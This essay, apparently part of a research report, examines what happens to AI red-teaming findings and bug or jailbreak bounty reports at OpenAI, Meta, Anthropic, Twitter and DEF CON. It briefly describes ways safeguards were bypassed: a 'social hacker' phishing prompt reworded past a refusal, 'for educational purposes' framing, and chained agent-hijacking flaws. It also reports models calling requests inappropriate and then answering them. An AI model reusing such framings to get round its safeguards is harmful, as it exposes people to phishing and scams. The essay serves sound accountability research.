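SecureBio also tested gpt-oss directly, through automated tests, longer design tasks and manual red teaming. It found the maliciously fine-tuned model generally better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, but less reliable and thorough than o3. After two newer Chinese models appeared, OpenAI made its own comparison. It concluded that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, and that releasing gpt-oss would therefore not significantly advance what open models could do.

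That finding is far more directly relevant to the release than most of the 22 recommendations, but it is not counted because SecureBio delivered it as a test result.

### Counting attacks at Meta

For Llama 2, an open-weight model it released in July 2023, Meta instead measured how hard testers had to work to make the model misbehave. The group of more than 350 people mixed outside experts with other testers. It included employees, contractors and staff of outside firms, some of whom specialized in law, policy, civil rights or election fraud.

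*Llama 2* (2023) defines a measure called γ (gamma), the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer:

γ = violating prompts found ÷ (number of testers × hours each tester worked)

For the smallest version of the model, γ, the average number of violating prompts a tester found per hour, fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. A tester found one about every 33 minutes at first, and about every 2 hours and 13 minutes by the end.

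Meta also tried old attacks on each new version:

share resisted = old violating prompts that no longer worked ÷ all violating prompts from the previous round

On average, the next version resisted 90 per cent of the prompts that had succeeded in one round. At that rate, it would have resisted 162 of 180 successful prompts and still failed on 18.

The 90 per cent figure probably overstates the improvement. Meta used data from the exercises to train the model, so a new version may have seen some of the prompts Meta then tested it on. γ is a better guide because testers kept inventing new attacks. But it also depends on the testers, who may become more skilled, run out of ideas or move on to harder subjects.

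Neither measure reflects severity. Testers rated the risk of each conversation on a five-point scale, but a mild insult and instructions for a bomb each add one to the count. A model could also reach a γ of zero by refusing everything. Meta checked for this separately and found that more safety training led to more mistaken refusals, though they remained rare on ordinary requests.

For doctors and lawyers, the definition of a violation matters most. In a separate test, Llama 2's chat model did relatively badly on "unqualified advice", a category that includes medical, legal and financial questions, partly because it sometimes omitted a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". If the family doctor had reported the calcium error to Meta, adding a disclaimer might have improved the model's score even if the patient still got the wrong advice.

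Meta's written examples are in some ways more informative than its figures. For example, testers noticed that some versions called a request inappropriate and then answered it anyway. Meta reported that the latest models no longer did this. SecureBio found similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost three years later, so a fault fixed at one company can still appear in another company's model.

### A retest with new wording

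Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives a more complete account. It describes about 149 hours of testing by HandshakeAI, an outside firm, before Meta released the model. The testers concentrated on sexual, violent and non-violent crimes, and on self-harm and suicide. Meta does not give their professions.

1. The testers made 58 attempts to get past the safeguards of Meta AI, the product built on the model. Each attempt was a series of reworded prompts and took more than an hour and a half on average.
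2. HandshakeAI judged 9 attempts successful, and Meta agreed with all 9.
3. Meta changed the system to address the types of attack in the report.
4. The testers returned to 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, and 2 still succeeded.

In the last step, the testers rewrote their requests and adapted to the model's replies instead of replaying old prompts. The system resisted 32 of the 34 attacks (94 per cent). That is close to Llama 2's 90 per cent, but this test was harder.

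The figures still don't give an adoption rate for the nine findings. The 34 attacks came from a wider set of earlier successes, and the report does not match each of the nine with a fix and a retest. Its summary says that Meta patched "the majority" of the successful attacks before launch, which implies that some remained unpatched.

Meta later published its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* in June 2026 and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* in July.

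### Fixes without a total

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint work on security testing with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

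The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by training its classifiers. In one case, OpenAI changed the product's configuration because harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. The two teams met about once a week throughout the attacks and repairs.

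The American fix was fast partly because of the kind of fault. Everyone could agree that a stranger should not control a user's session, and engineers could check whether the attack still worked. OpenAI does not say how many of the British reports led to each kind of fix, or whether any led to no fix, so outsiders cannot calculate an adoption rate.

### How to read an adoption rate

An overall adoption rate gives every recommendation equal weight. Suppose doctors send a company ten findings, eight about badly formatted references and two about dangerous doses. Correcting only the references would give an adoption rate of 80 per cent, but patients would be safer if the company corrected only the doses, which would give a rate of 20 per cent.

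In the gpt-oss review, by contrast, the overall rate makes OpenAI look worse than it should. OpenAI implemented 83 per cent of the urgent recommendations and 27 per cent of the others, by METR's count. Putting the urgent ones first was sensible given a short deadline. They may also have been easier to carry out, since several only required OpenAI to explain or report something more clearly.

Partial fixes make the numbers less certain. METR asked for graphs showing how scores changed when the model had more computing time or more attempts, in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it added them for both. METR found them for only one evaluation but counted the item as implemented. It gave no credit for the request about criteria, which OpenAI had partly addressed. Someone else could reasonably have scored both items differently.

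Adopting every recommendation isn't always desirable, because handling advice well includes refusing bad advice. METR wanted OpenAI to check ProtocolQA more thoroughly, while another urgent recommendation was to leave it out of the thresholds. OpenAI had good reason to keep its most demanding biology test.

A more useful tally would list each recommendation separately and let readers judge. Here is how the request for graphs might look:

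| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The original request | Show how scores change with more computing time or attempts, in biology and cybersecurity |
| Who made it, and how urgent it was | METR; urgent |
| Whether it was within scope | Yes |
| The company's decision and reason | Adopted; OpenAI says it added graphs for both fields |
| What the reviewer found afterwards | Graphs for one evaluation; counted as implemented |
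| Effect on the result | In the published biology graph, combining more answers did not raise the score |
| What remains to be done | Confirm where the cybersecurity graphs are |

A tally of red-teaming findings would also need to record the model version, the error rate before and after the fix, and the result of a retest with reworded prompts. It should list requests that the company ruled out of scope, because otherwise a company could raise its adoption rate by narrowing the scope. The reviewer should rate the severity of findings before knowing which ones the company will accept.

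METR's later work comes closer to this. In 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It published one review of the report as written and another that allowed for the corrections METR expected. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each issue as minor, significant or critical, and an appendix identifies which issues the corrections would resolve.

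The expected corrections would resolve one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant issues and three minor ones. The significant issue to be resolved was Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met the company's threshold for automating research, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

A rate of two in nine is not as poor as it sounds, because most of the remaining issues concerned how Anthropic had designed the survey or argued from it, and rewording a sentence could not fix them. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. Readers can see this because METR published the individual issues as well as its overall verdict.

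## What do bug bounties show about following a report to its end?

METR could trace what happened to its recommendations because it had listed each one and later checked it. People who report security faults in ordinary software have worked in a similar way for decades. Many use bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reports of faults that meet published rules. Most of these reporters are security specialists rather than doctors or lawyers, so their experience serves here as a comparison.

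### The life of a security report

Suppose a researcher finds a fault in appointment software that many hospitals install. By changing one number in a web address, a patient who has logged in can read other patients' records. This example is invented, but a report like it would normally go through the following steps, though not always in this order:

1. **Reproduction.** An engineer at the software company follows the researcher's instructions and sees another patient's record.
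2. **Identifier.** An authorised organisation gives the fault a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue of software faults, so that everyone can refer to the same one.
3. **Severity score.** Someone answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account. A formula called CVSS turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10.
4. **Owner.** A manager gives the fault to the team that maintains the code.
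5. **Deadline.** The researcher agrees to stay silent for a set period, often 90 days, and may publish afterwards even if the company has done nothing.
6. **Fix.** The team changes the code so that it checks whose record a patient is asking for.
7. **Retest.** The researcher or a tester repeats the original steps and tries some variations.
8. **Publication.** The company issues a notice that lists the affected versions and usually credits the researcher.

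The waiting period gives companies time to fix a fault before the public learns of it (Fortune, 2024), but many reports are never published. Companies that pay bounties can typically refuse publication, according to the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harm caused by algorithms. It adds that the businesses running bounty platforms tend to favour those companies when deciding what to release.

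The next table compares the hospital fault with a finding from a clinician or a regional expert.

| Step | Fault in hospital software | Expert's finding about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The same steps usually give the same result | The same prompt can produce a wrong answer once and a correct one the next time |
| Identifier | Public CVE number | No public number |
| Severity | Published formula | The tester's own rating, with reasons |
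| Owner | The team that maintains the code | Could be training, product or policy staff |
| Deadline | Often 90 days | None in OpenAI's account of its process |
| Fix | A change to particular lines of code | Retraining, a filter, a new instruction, a warning or nothing |
| Retest | The original attack and variations on it | Seldom on record |
| Publication | A notice about that fault | Perhaps an example in a system card |

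Only some of these differences come from the technology. A model's answers vary, and engineers cannot correct what it says about calcium tablets by editing one line. But a company could still give the family doctor's finding a number, name someone responsible for it and tell her what it decided. OpenAI already tracked each finding from the security firms that tested GPT-6 Astra.

The severity score is also less scientific than it looks. Under CVSS 3.1, the hospital fault would score 6.5, or "medium", because an attacker could read every patient's record but not alter or delete any. Many patients would call that fault severe. The formula is useful mainly because two people who answer its questions the same way get the same score.

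### Twitter pays for reports of bias

In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo preview software seemed to crop out Black faces more often than white ones. Twitter's study confirmed that the model did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021 the company began showing ordinary photographs uncropped in its mobile app, according to a company post republished by Machine Learning Times.

That summer, Twitter offered prizes for finding further harms in the cropping model. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, identify this as the first bias bounty. Entrants received the model and its code, and had a week to explain a harm and submit the material needed to reproduce it. Four judges gave points for the type of harm, then adjusted them for its severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. Five winners shared $7,000.

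The entries showed that the model also disadvantaged elderly and disabled people, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). Third prize went to @RoyaPak, who used bilingual memes to show that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic, 9to5Mac reported. Kucenko and colleagues describe one winner as an electrical engineer and a researcher on technology and human rights. That winner was very probably Roya Pakzad, who later tested GPT-4 in Farsi.

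Twitter had begun to abandon automatic cropping about three months before the winners were announced, so their findings cannot have caused that decision. No public record links any winning entry to a later change. There may have been little left to fix, since Twitter had already dealt with the problem, mainly by showing people the whole picture. The first-prize winner, a doctoral student in computer science, argued that such harms often come from a product's design rather than a bug.

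The team behind the contest did not last long. *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Twitter eliminated the job of Rumman Chowdhury, who had led its AI ethics team, after Elon Musk took over the company in October 2022. Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty. A CVE entry, by contrast, stays in a catalogue that the software company does not control, even if the company loses its security staff.

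In January 2022, Josh Kenway and four colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, which included a case study of Twitter's contest. They interviewed people who ran bounties and reviewed how companies had handled security reports, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022).

Kenway and colleagues saw promise in Twitter's contest but criticised its scoring. Because Twitter gave more points to harms that affected more people, entrants had less reason to look for bias against small groups, such as trans people. Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so outsiders could not see how the judges applied the rules. It also gave nothing to the users who had first complained. Kenway and colleagues thought the contest was fairly safe for Twitter because it had already published the model's faults and partly retired it.

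More broadly, they advised that a company needs a "digestive system" for reports of harm, meaning staff and procedures to rank, assess and act on them. Without one, a bounty would only collect complaints. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) raises the related objection that companies write the severity rules themselves and the public rarely has a say in how they judge reports.

Few organisations followed Twitter in running a bias bounty. Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 and found five programmes, including Twitter's, all from American organisations. The other four came from the US Department of Defense, the bounty platform Bugcrowd and two nonprofits. None came from a company that makes a leading chatbot.

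### Which harms qualify now

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for security faults, depending on severity and impact. It excluded the content of ChatGPT's answers, saying that safety problems in a model are rarely separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. People could report bad answers through another form, without payment. The stereotypes Pakzad found and the calcium error the doctor found would both have gone there.

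OpenAI's routes for reporting security faults and for reporting content still differ. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI. It found that OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had arrangements for coordinating with other organisations and for publication, while its content form had neither.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a bounty for safety. The table sets out its rules beside those of two programmes for jailbreaks.

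| Programme | What qualifies | Who may enter | Top reward | What reporters can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty (2026) | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account controls | Anyone may apply | $7,500 | Review by safety and security staff, who may move a report between programmes |
| OpenAI biology bounty (from July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | $50,000 | News of changes to the rules |
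| Anthropic classifier bounty (May 2025) | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Invited researchers | $25,000 | Detailed instructions and timely feedback |

The safety bounty comes closest to accepting a doctor's finding. OpenAI (2026) says it may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems that come with clear recommended fixes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The family doctor could explain exactly what the chatbot should have told the patient, but not how to change the model so that it gave that answer without making its other answers worse.

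OpenAI requires the fault to appear at least half the time for one kind of attack, in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent. That is reasonable for an attack, because an unreliable one is less useful to a criminal, but it would be a poor rule for medical advice. A chatbot error that gave one patient in twenty a dangerous answer would not meet this threshold and could still harm many people.

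Google also separates attacks from bad answers. Its programme distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three, and Longpre and colleagues report that it sends content violations to other channels. Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, with a top reward of $30,000. Microsoft opened a bounty for its AI-powered Bing in October 2023, with rewards of up to $15,000 for security faults, such as one that let an attacker change how the chatbot behaved towards another user.

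The sums give some idea of the companies' priorities. The largest prize pool Kucenko and colleagues found for a bias bounty was $24,000, shared among all the winners. Anthropic offered slightly more for a single universal jailbreak, and OpenAI now offers about twice as much.

### What the jailbreak bounties found

The people who enter these bounties are mostly specialists in attacking models, so the results are useful mainly for what companies publish about them.

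Anthropic has released the most information about its bug bounties. It first invited people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it later used to protect Claude Opus 4. To win up to $15,000, an entrant had to find one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none succeeded. Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

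In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a protected version of Claude. HackerOne, the bounty platform that ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that four teams found universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks and earned $55,000 between them. It says the results helped Anthropic validate and strengthen its classifiers. To follow these reports to their end, an outsider would also need to know which weakness each team used, what Anthropic changed, and whether the same jailbreaks worked afterwards.

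In May, Anthropic moved on to a bounty for classifiers it had not yet released. It limited the bounty to invited researchers so that it could answer them promptly, and transferred them to a new programme when it launched Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). In its report on the model's safeguards, Anthropic used the bounty as part of its evidence on how well they worked. In this case, at least, the company named a specific decision that the testing would inform.

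OpenAI's biology bounties are harder to follow. In the autumn of 2025, it offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), it also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts, which partly meets Willison's objection. The 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5 had five questions and covered only the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool.

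In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000. It did not say in that announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes, and it does not appear to have published results since. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had and it wanted more reports of the same kind.

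During OpenAI's 2025 contest for its open-weight models, Weedon asked the company to explain which risks it chose to address and whether findings led to "meaningful changes or merely documentation".

### The promise at DEF CON in 2023

Findings from public exercises can be easier to trace, because the organisers have their own reasons to publish. In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, let visitors test eight language models from several companies. Chowdhury, who had by then co-founded Humane Intelligence, was the exercise's lead coordinator. She told O'Brien beforehand that the event would be "a direct pipeline to give feedback to companies", and that the organisers would spend months writing up what people found.

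Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They included 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Participants chose from 21 challenges and submitted 2,702 attempts. Judges accepted 76 per cent of the attempts to produce faulty mathematics and 45 per cent of those to produce legal misinformation, ITPro Today reported. As with the Singapore figures, people chose what to submit, so these rates do not show how often a chatbot misleads someone with an ordinary legal question.

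Some findings were similar to those of the regional experts in Singapore. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023) reports that one model discriminated against a job candidate because of caste, and that translations were inconsistent. Another answer referred to a 28th amendment to the US Constitution, which has only 27 amendments.

The organisers kept part of their promise. They wrote the report and gave it to the companies before publication, and staff from Google and Cohere helped write it. But the published data did not identify which company's model produced each answer, according to the report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The models were hard to compare anyway, because some companies had supplied research versions with little safety training and others had supplied complete products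 with extra filters.

An outsider therefore cannot ask the right company whether it has corrected the model that invented an amendment. The summary suggests that companies use the conversations as a benchmark, but it lists no changes they made. The findings reached the companies, but there is no public record of what happened to them after that.

### Two hundred reports about one model

The organisers changed the format in 2024. They chose a single model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and had its developers present. One bad answer had been enough to score in 2023, but participants now had to write a report showing that the model regularly failed to perform as described in its documentation, as CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

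This solved a problem that affects most findings about AI. There is no standard definition of a flaw, so the organisers used OLMo's model card, a document describing what the model was for and how well it worked, and made its claims deliberately ambitious. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, describe how the judging worked:

1. A participant collected prompts and answers on a platform that logged everything, so nobody could hide the attempts that had failed to produce an error.
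2. The participant wrote an argument that these answers contradicted the model card.
3. Judges asked whether the problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it really violated the card.
4. They returned most reports at the first check, usually because the participant had given one example of a known weakness.
5. Participants could discuss the rejection with the judges, with help from volunteers who took their side, and then try again.
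6. If a report showed that the model card needed to change, the participant received a bounty.

On the first day, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 prize for a single good prompt, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. People could produce individual jailbreaks in bulk, so by that evening the judges had stopped paying $50 for them.

The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available. One of them, a security engineer, first submitted single prompts and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate a general failure and eventually earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

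The clearest outcome concerned legal advice. A participant with a background in policy research noticed that OLMo's model card seemed to support using the model for this purpose, and showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The developers changed the card to rule out this use and published the old and new versions. This is one of the few cases in which an outsider can trace a finding about legal advice from the person who reported it to a dated change.

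However, the change was only to OLMo's model card, so the model could presumably still give bad legal advice to anyone who had not read the card. McGregor and colleagues wrote that later versions of OLMo and its safety filter would benefit from the reports, but their account ends before any retest. They also learned from the reports that they had made a mistake in setting up the filter. It asked OLMo to refuse a dangerous request when it could have blocked the answer outright.

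Judging the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needs review. Most participants were hackers with similar interests, which kept the range of subjects manageable, and the judges could still call on legal specialists. McGregor and colleagues warn that companies with a broader public should expect reports on medicine, law and culture that their staff are not qualified to assess. They suggest that a company that cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse.

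That advice is sensible for a research model, but it gives a company an easy way to close a report. If the only test is whether a model behaves as its documentation says, the company can claim less in the documentation. OpenAI would find this harder with its health products, because ChatGPT Health is meant for questions about users' health.

### Would a common reporting system help?

Longpre and Appel's 2025 proposal for a standard flaw report has since become a working prototype, FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues built it after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They argue that reporting AI flaws is decades behind reporting software vulnerabilities. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and people who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form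 for each company.

The family doctor could use the system to report the calcium error she found. She would first say whether the flaw had already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involved child sexual abuse material. Her answers would determine which further questions appeared. She would have to complete only six fields but could fill in up to 30. She could then send the same report to several developers and public databases.

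The form could also fix a weakness in her original report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version a person used and how they accessed it, but most existing forms only have a field for the model's name.

One objection, which OpenAI gave in 2023, is that a biased or unsafe answer often has no single fix. People may also disagree about how serious it is. Both are true of many findings in this field. In the Singaporean tester's example, the three prisoners' Chinese, Indian and Malay names might reflect the training text, the later fine-tuning or chance. Correcting that one story would not stop the model from writing similar ones.

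But security reporting depends less on a single fix than the objection assumes. A company can record that it has reduced an error from 60 per cent of answers to 5 per cent, or that it has decided to leave the model unchanged. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* points out that organisations need not address every risk that testers find. The tester needs a decision and a reason, and the company can give her both before it finds a complete remedy. The judges in Las Vegas also showed that outsiders can turn one bad answer into evidence of a general fault if someone explains the standard and lets them try again.

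Disagreement about severity is a harder problem. A shared score could repeat Twitter's mistake of giving more weight to harms that affect large groups. Experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted a rating to distinguish harm to one person from harm to society. Even the companies' own specialists lack a common scale. When Anthropic published a proposed severity scale for jailbreaks of Fable 5, it acknowledged that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. A practical compromise would be to record the expert's rating and the company's side by side, with reasons, so that a doctor's "high" would stay on record if an engineer changed it to "low".

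Disclosure deadlines might be simpler for many experts' findings than for security faults. Researchers keep a software fault secret because criminals could use it before the company repairs it. Learning that a chatbot gives bad advice about calcium wouldn't help criminals, and patients would be safer if they knew. Findings about biological weapons and some jailbreaks are different because people could misuse them.

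The larger difficulty comes after a report is delivered. An easier form would bring in more reports, and two hundred kept a panel of specialists busy for a whole weekend. None of the organisations that Longpre and colleagues consulted represents clinicians, and most were in North America or Europe, so the people best able to assess a medical error or a stereotype from Lagos had little part in the design.

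FLARE-AI also leaves the later steps of a security report to whoever receives it. It does not require a developer to reply, name an owner, meet a deadline or invite the reporter to retest. It keeps no central store of reports, which protects reporters' control over their findings and gives attackers less to steal, but someone else would have to record what each developer did. Longpre and colleagues leave for future research how the system affects reporting rates and how quickly reports are sorted.

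## Why do findings get lost, and who can check?

With a standard form such as FLARE-AI, the family doctor could send her report about calcium to several companies at once, but none of them would have to tell her what they did about it. Her finding could also get lost because the model has changed since she tested it or because her complaint doesn't fit any rule. Or engineers may fix the answer to her exact prompt while similar questions still produce the same mistake.

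### The model changes after testing

Ahmad and colleagues begin their list of red teaming's limits with the fact that models and products keep changing, so a risk that testers found in one exercise may be "no longer reflected in an updated system". A GPT-4o tester quoted in Sherwood News' 2024 article *The crash test dummies for new AI models* tried five or six versions in three months. A fault in the second version could have disappeared by the fourth without anyone acting on the tester's report.

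Later changes can also make an old finding more serious. For example, a model that can write a fraudulent email is more dangerous once it can also send it. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, told Murgia that "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". She wanted a public ledger of incidents involving language models, like those for cybersecurity and consumer fraud. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety specialist on the same team, worried about the plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. He asked the Financial Times (2023) what would happen if a chatbot could post someone's private information online or get into their bank account.

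Findings go out of date because models constantly change, but that doesn't explain why a company would lose track of them. CSET (2025) points out that a red-teaming exercise captures a model at one moment, so a company that wants to follow changes has to repeat the exercise regularly or build it into its routine testing. OpenAI reran its biologists' prompts on GPT-5 and old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, so it could also rerun prompts that exposed medical errors.

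### No rule covers the fault

Ahmad and colleagues say that working out which of the testers' examples existing policies cover is "a key challenge". If missing rules were the main reason findings got lost, companies would fix the faults that break a rule and leave the rest. Boru Gollo's experience fits this prediction. OpenAI removed the list of ways to kill a Nigerian, but there is no public sign that it dealt with the prejudiced tone he also reported.

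Other cases fit less well. OpenAI acted on GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, even though this was partly a user experience problem. It also wrote new guides to address emotional reliance. A company can write a missing rule if it considers the subject important.

Some findings would be hard to turn into a rule for any single model. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who tested GPT-4, said that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system under test, whereas GPT-4 could affect public institutions and people's trust in them. He proposed "violet teaming". A red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it, while a violet team would defend the institutions the system might damage. For example, a company could give early access to people who build fraud detection tools.

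Suppose a tester warned that one person could use a model to flood a town council with thousands of convincing letters from invented residents. The company could train its model to refuse such requests, but people could still use other models to write the letters. The council would probably never see the warning, even though it would be the most useful to them.

Ovadya also doubted that companies should decide alone where to draw the line. He wanted a representative sample of the people affected to study the technology and make recommendations. On his advice, Meta had tried small assemblies of this kind on climate misinformation, in five countries. Twitter had also agreed to try one, but then almost everyone he was working with there lost their jobs. Staff turnover can end a company's interest in outside advice, whatever its rules cover, and this may also have happened with Twitter's bias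 bounty.

### The company chooses the questions

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen early results and know what the model should be able to do. Outside testers can then narrow or widen the range of subjects. Drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, CSET argues that a company organising a red team is predicting how its model will affect the world. That prediction influences who joins the team, which scenarios they try and what developers do with the results.

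Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Drawing on 26 interviews and visits to three public red-teaming events, they found that members of the public could evaluate systems companies had already built but could not shape systems still in development. For example, a lawyer at such an event can report that a chatbot gives tenants bad advice, but it is too late for her to question whether the company should have built a chatbot for tenants at all.

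Singh and colleagues also want red teams to examine organisations. They write that red teaming in other fields often reveals organisational gaps that can cause a system to fail. At an AI company, this could mean asking who reads the doctor's report and whether that person can delay a launch.

Feffer and colleagues surveyed recent cases and research for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that the purpose of an exercise was often vague and that organisers differed over which decisions the results should inform. If nobody has decided beforehand what result would require action, it is easy to file a finding without acting on it.

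These criticisms mainly explain why some faults never become findings, and are less useful for explaining what happens to a report after the company receives it. Nathan Labenz, another GPT-4 tester, could test whatever he liked but still struggled to get answers from OpenAI.

### One prompt fixed, the general fault left

Nathan Labenz, the founder of Waymark and an early OpenAI customer, came from the AI business rather than a field such as medicine or law, so his account is useful as a comparison. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he describes a prompt he used in 2022 to test GPT-4 on spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personalised message to trick a particular person. He told GPT-4 that it was "a social hacker" and would go to jail if the target noticed.

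The prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 before GPT-4 Turbo, which was released in November 2023 and refused it. Labenz then wrote a subtler prompt, with no special jailbreak technique, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same job the earlier versions had done. He thought OpenAI could fix the problem at modest cost but had not made it a priority, though he could imagine a decent argument for that choice.

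After GPT-4's release, Ovadya asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for scam emails and conspiracy propaganda "for educational purposes", and both complied on the first try, according to Futurism's *How About a Break?*. He concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough".

Two people tried a few prompts on models from 2023, which is too little evidence to show how common such narrow fixes are. Meta's retest of Muse Spark with reworded attacks shows that broader fixes are possible.

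CSET suggests that researchers could measure the difference by calculating the edit distance between prompts that get past the safeguards on different versions of a model. In its simplest form, this is the number of characters someone has to add, remove or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "hacker" to "worker" takes three replacements, so the edit distance is 3. If attackers had to change only a few characters to get round a fix, the fix would probably be narrow.

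The measure's weakness is that changing one word can change the meaning, as when "a social worker" becomes "a social hacker". A long prompt can also keep its meaning after someone has changed nearly every word. For the calcium error, a doctor would be better able to judge whether two questions were medically the same.

### What testers say about being heard

Sherwood News interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's models: Labenz, Leonard Tang of the testing company Haize Labs, and two who remained anonymous because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. Most said OpenAI had listened to their feedback and made changes to address the problems they found. Most also thought the company took safety seriously and had a well-designed process.

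One GPT-4 tester described the OpenAI staff running the process as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". The process was hectic, though testers had time to finish their tests. The same pressure could affect the follow-up, since someone has to read every report, compare it with others and reply.

The four accounts are encouraging, but the Sherwood News article doesn't link any particular report to a change. OpenAI had paid Haize Labs for its work, and Anthropic was also a customer, so Tang had a business reason to speak well of both companies. The article doesn't identify any of the four as a clinician or lawyer.

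Labenz's own essay is much more critical. 80,000 Hours dates his account to 22 November 2023, during the crisis that followed the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman. Labenz writes that he tested GPT-4 for two months, working 80 hours a week without pay. That is roughly 700 hours, compared with 10 to 40 for the testers Murgia interviewed. He estimated that about 30 people took part while he was there and that only half were engaged. He received little direction or feedback from OpenAI.

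Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests. Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and the model answered. He told OpenAI he supported GPT-4's release because the benefits would outweigh the harm. He also warned that the company did not have the model under control, and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety.

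OpenAI thanked him for the feedback. When he asked, it would not tell him whether it had set conditions for releasing GPT-4 or what it would do if it could not control later models.

Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research and, at their suggestion, spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. OpenAI learned of the conversation and removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company. The board member later told him that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter internally.

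A company has good reason to object when a tester discusses an unreleased product with friends, but a board member is partly responsible for overseeing the company. The episode suggests that a tester with serious doubts had no accepted way to reach the board. This is Labenz's account, and OpenAI may remember it differently.

He also gave OpenAI credit for what it did next. Weeks later it launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested. In 2023 OpenAI committed to independent audits of its models' behaviour, which he had recommended in his red-team report. Several companies made similar promises to the White House, so his report may not have been the reason. OpenAI may have acted on much of what he said without telling him.

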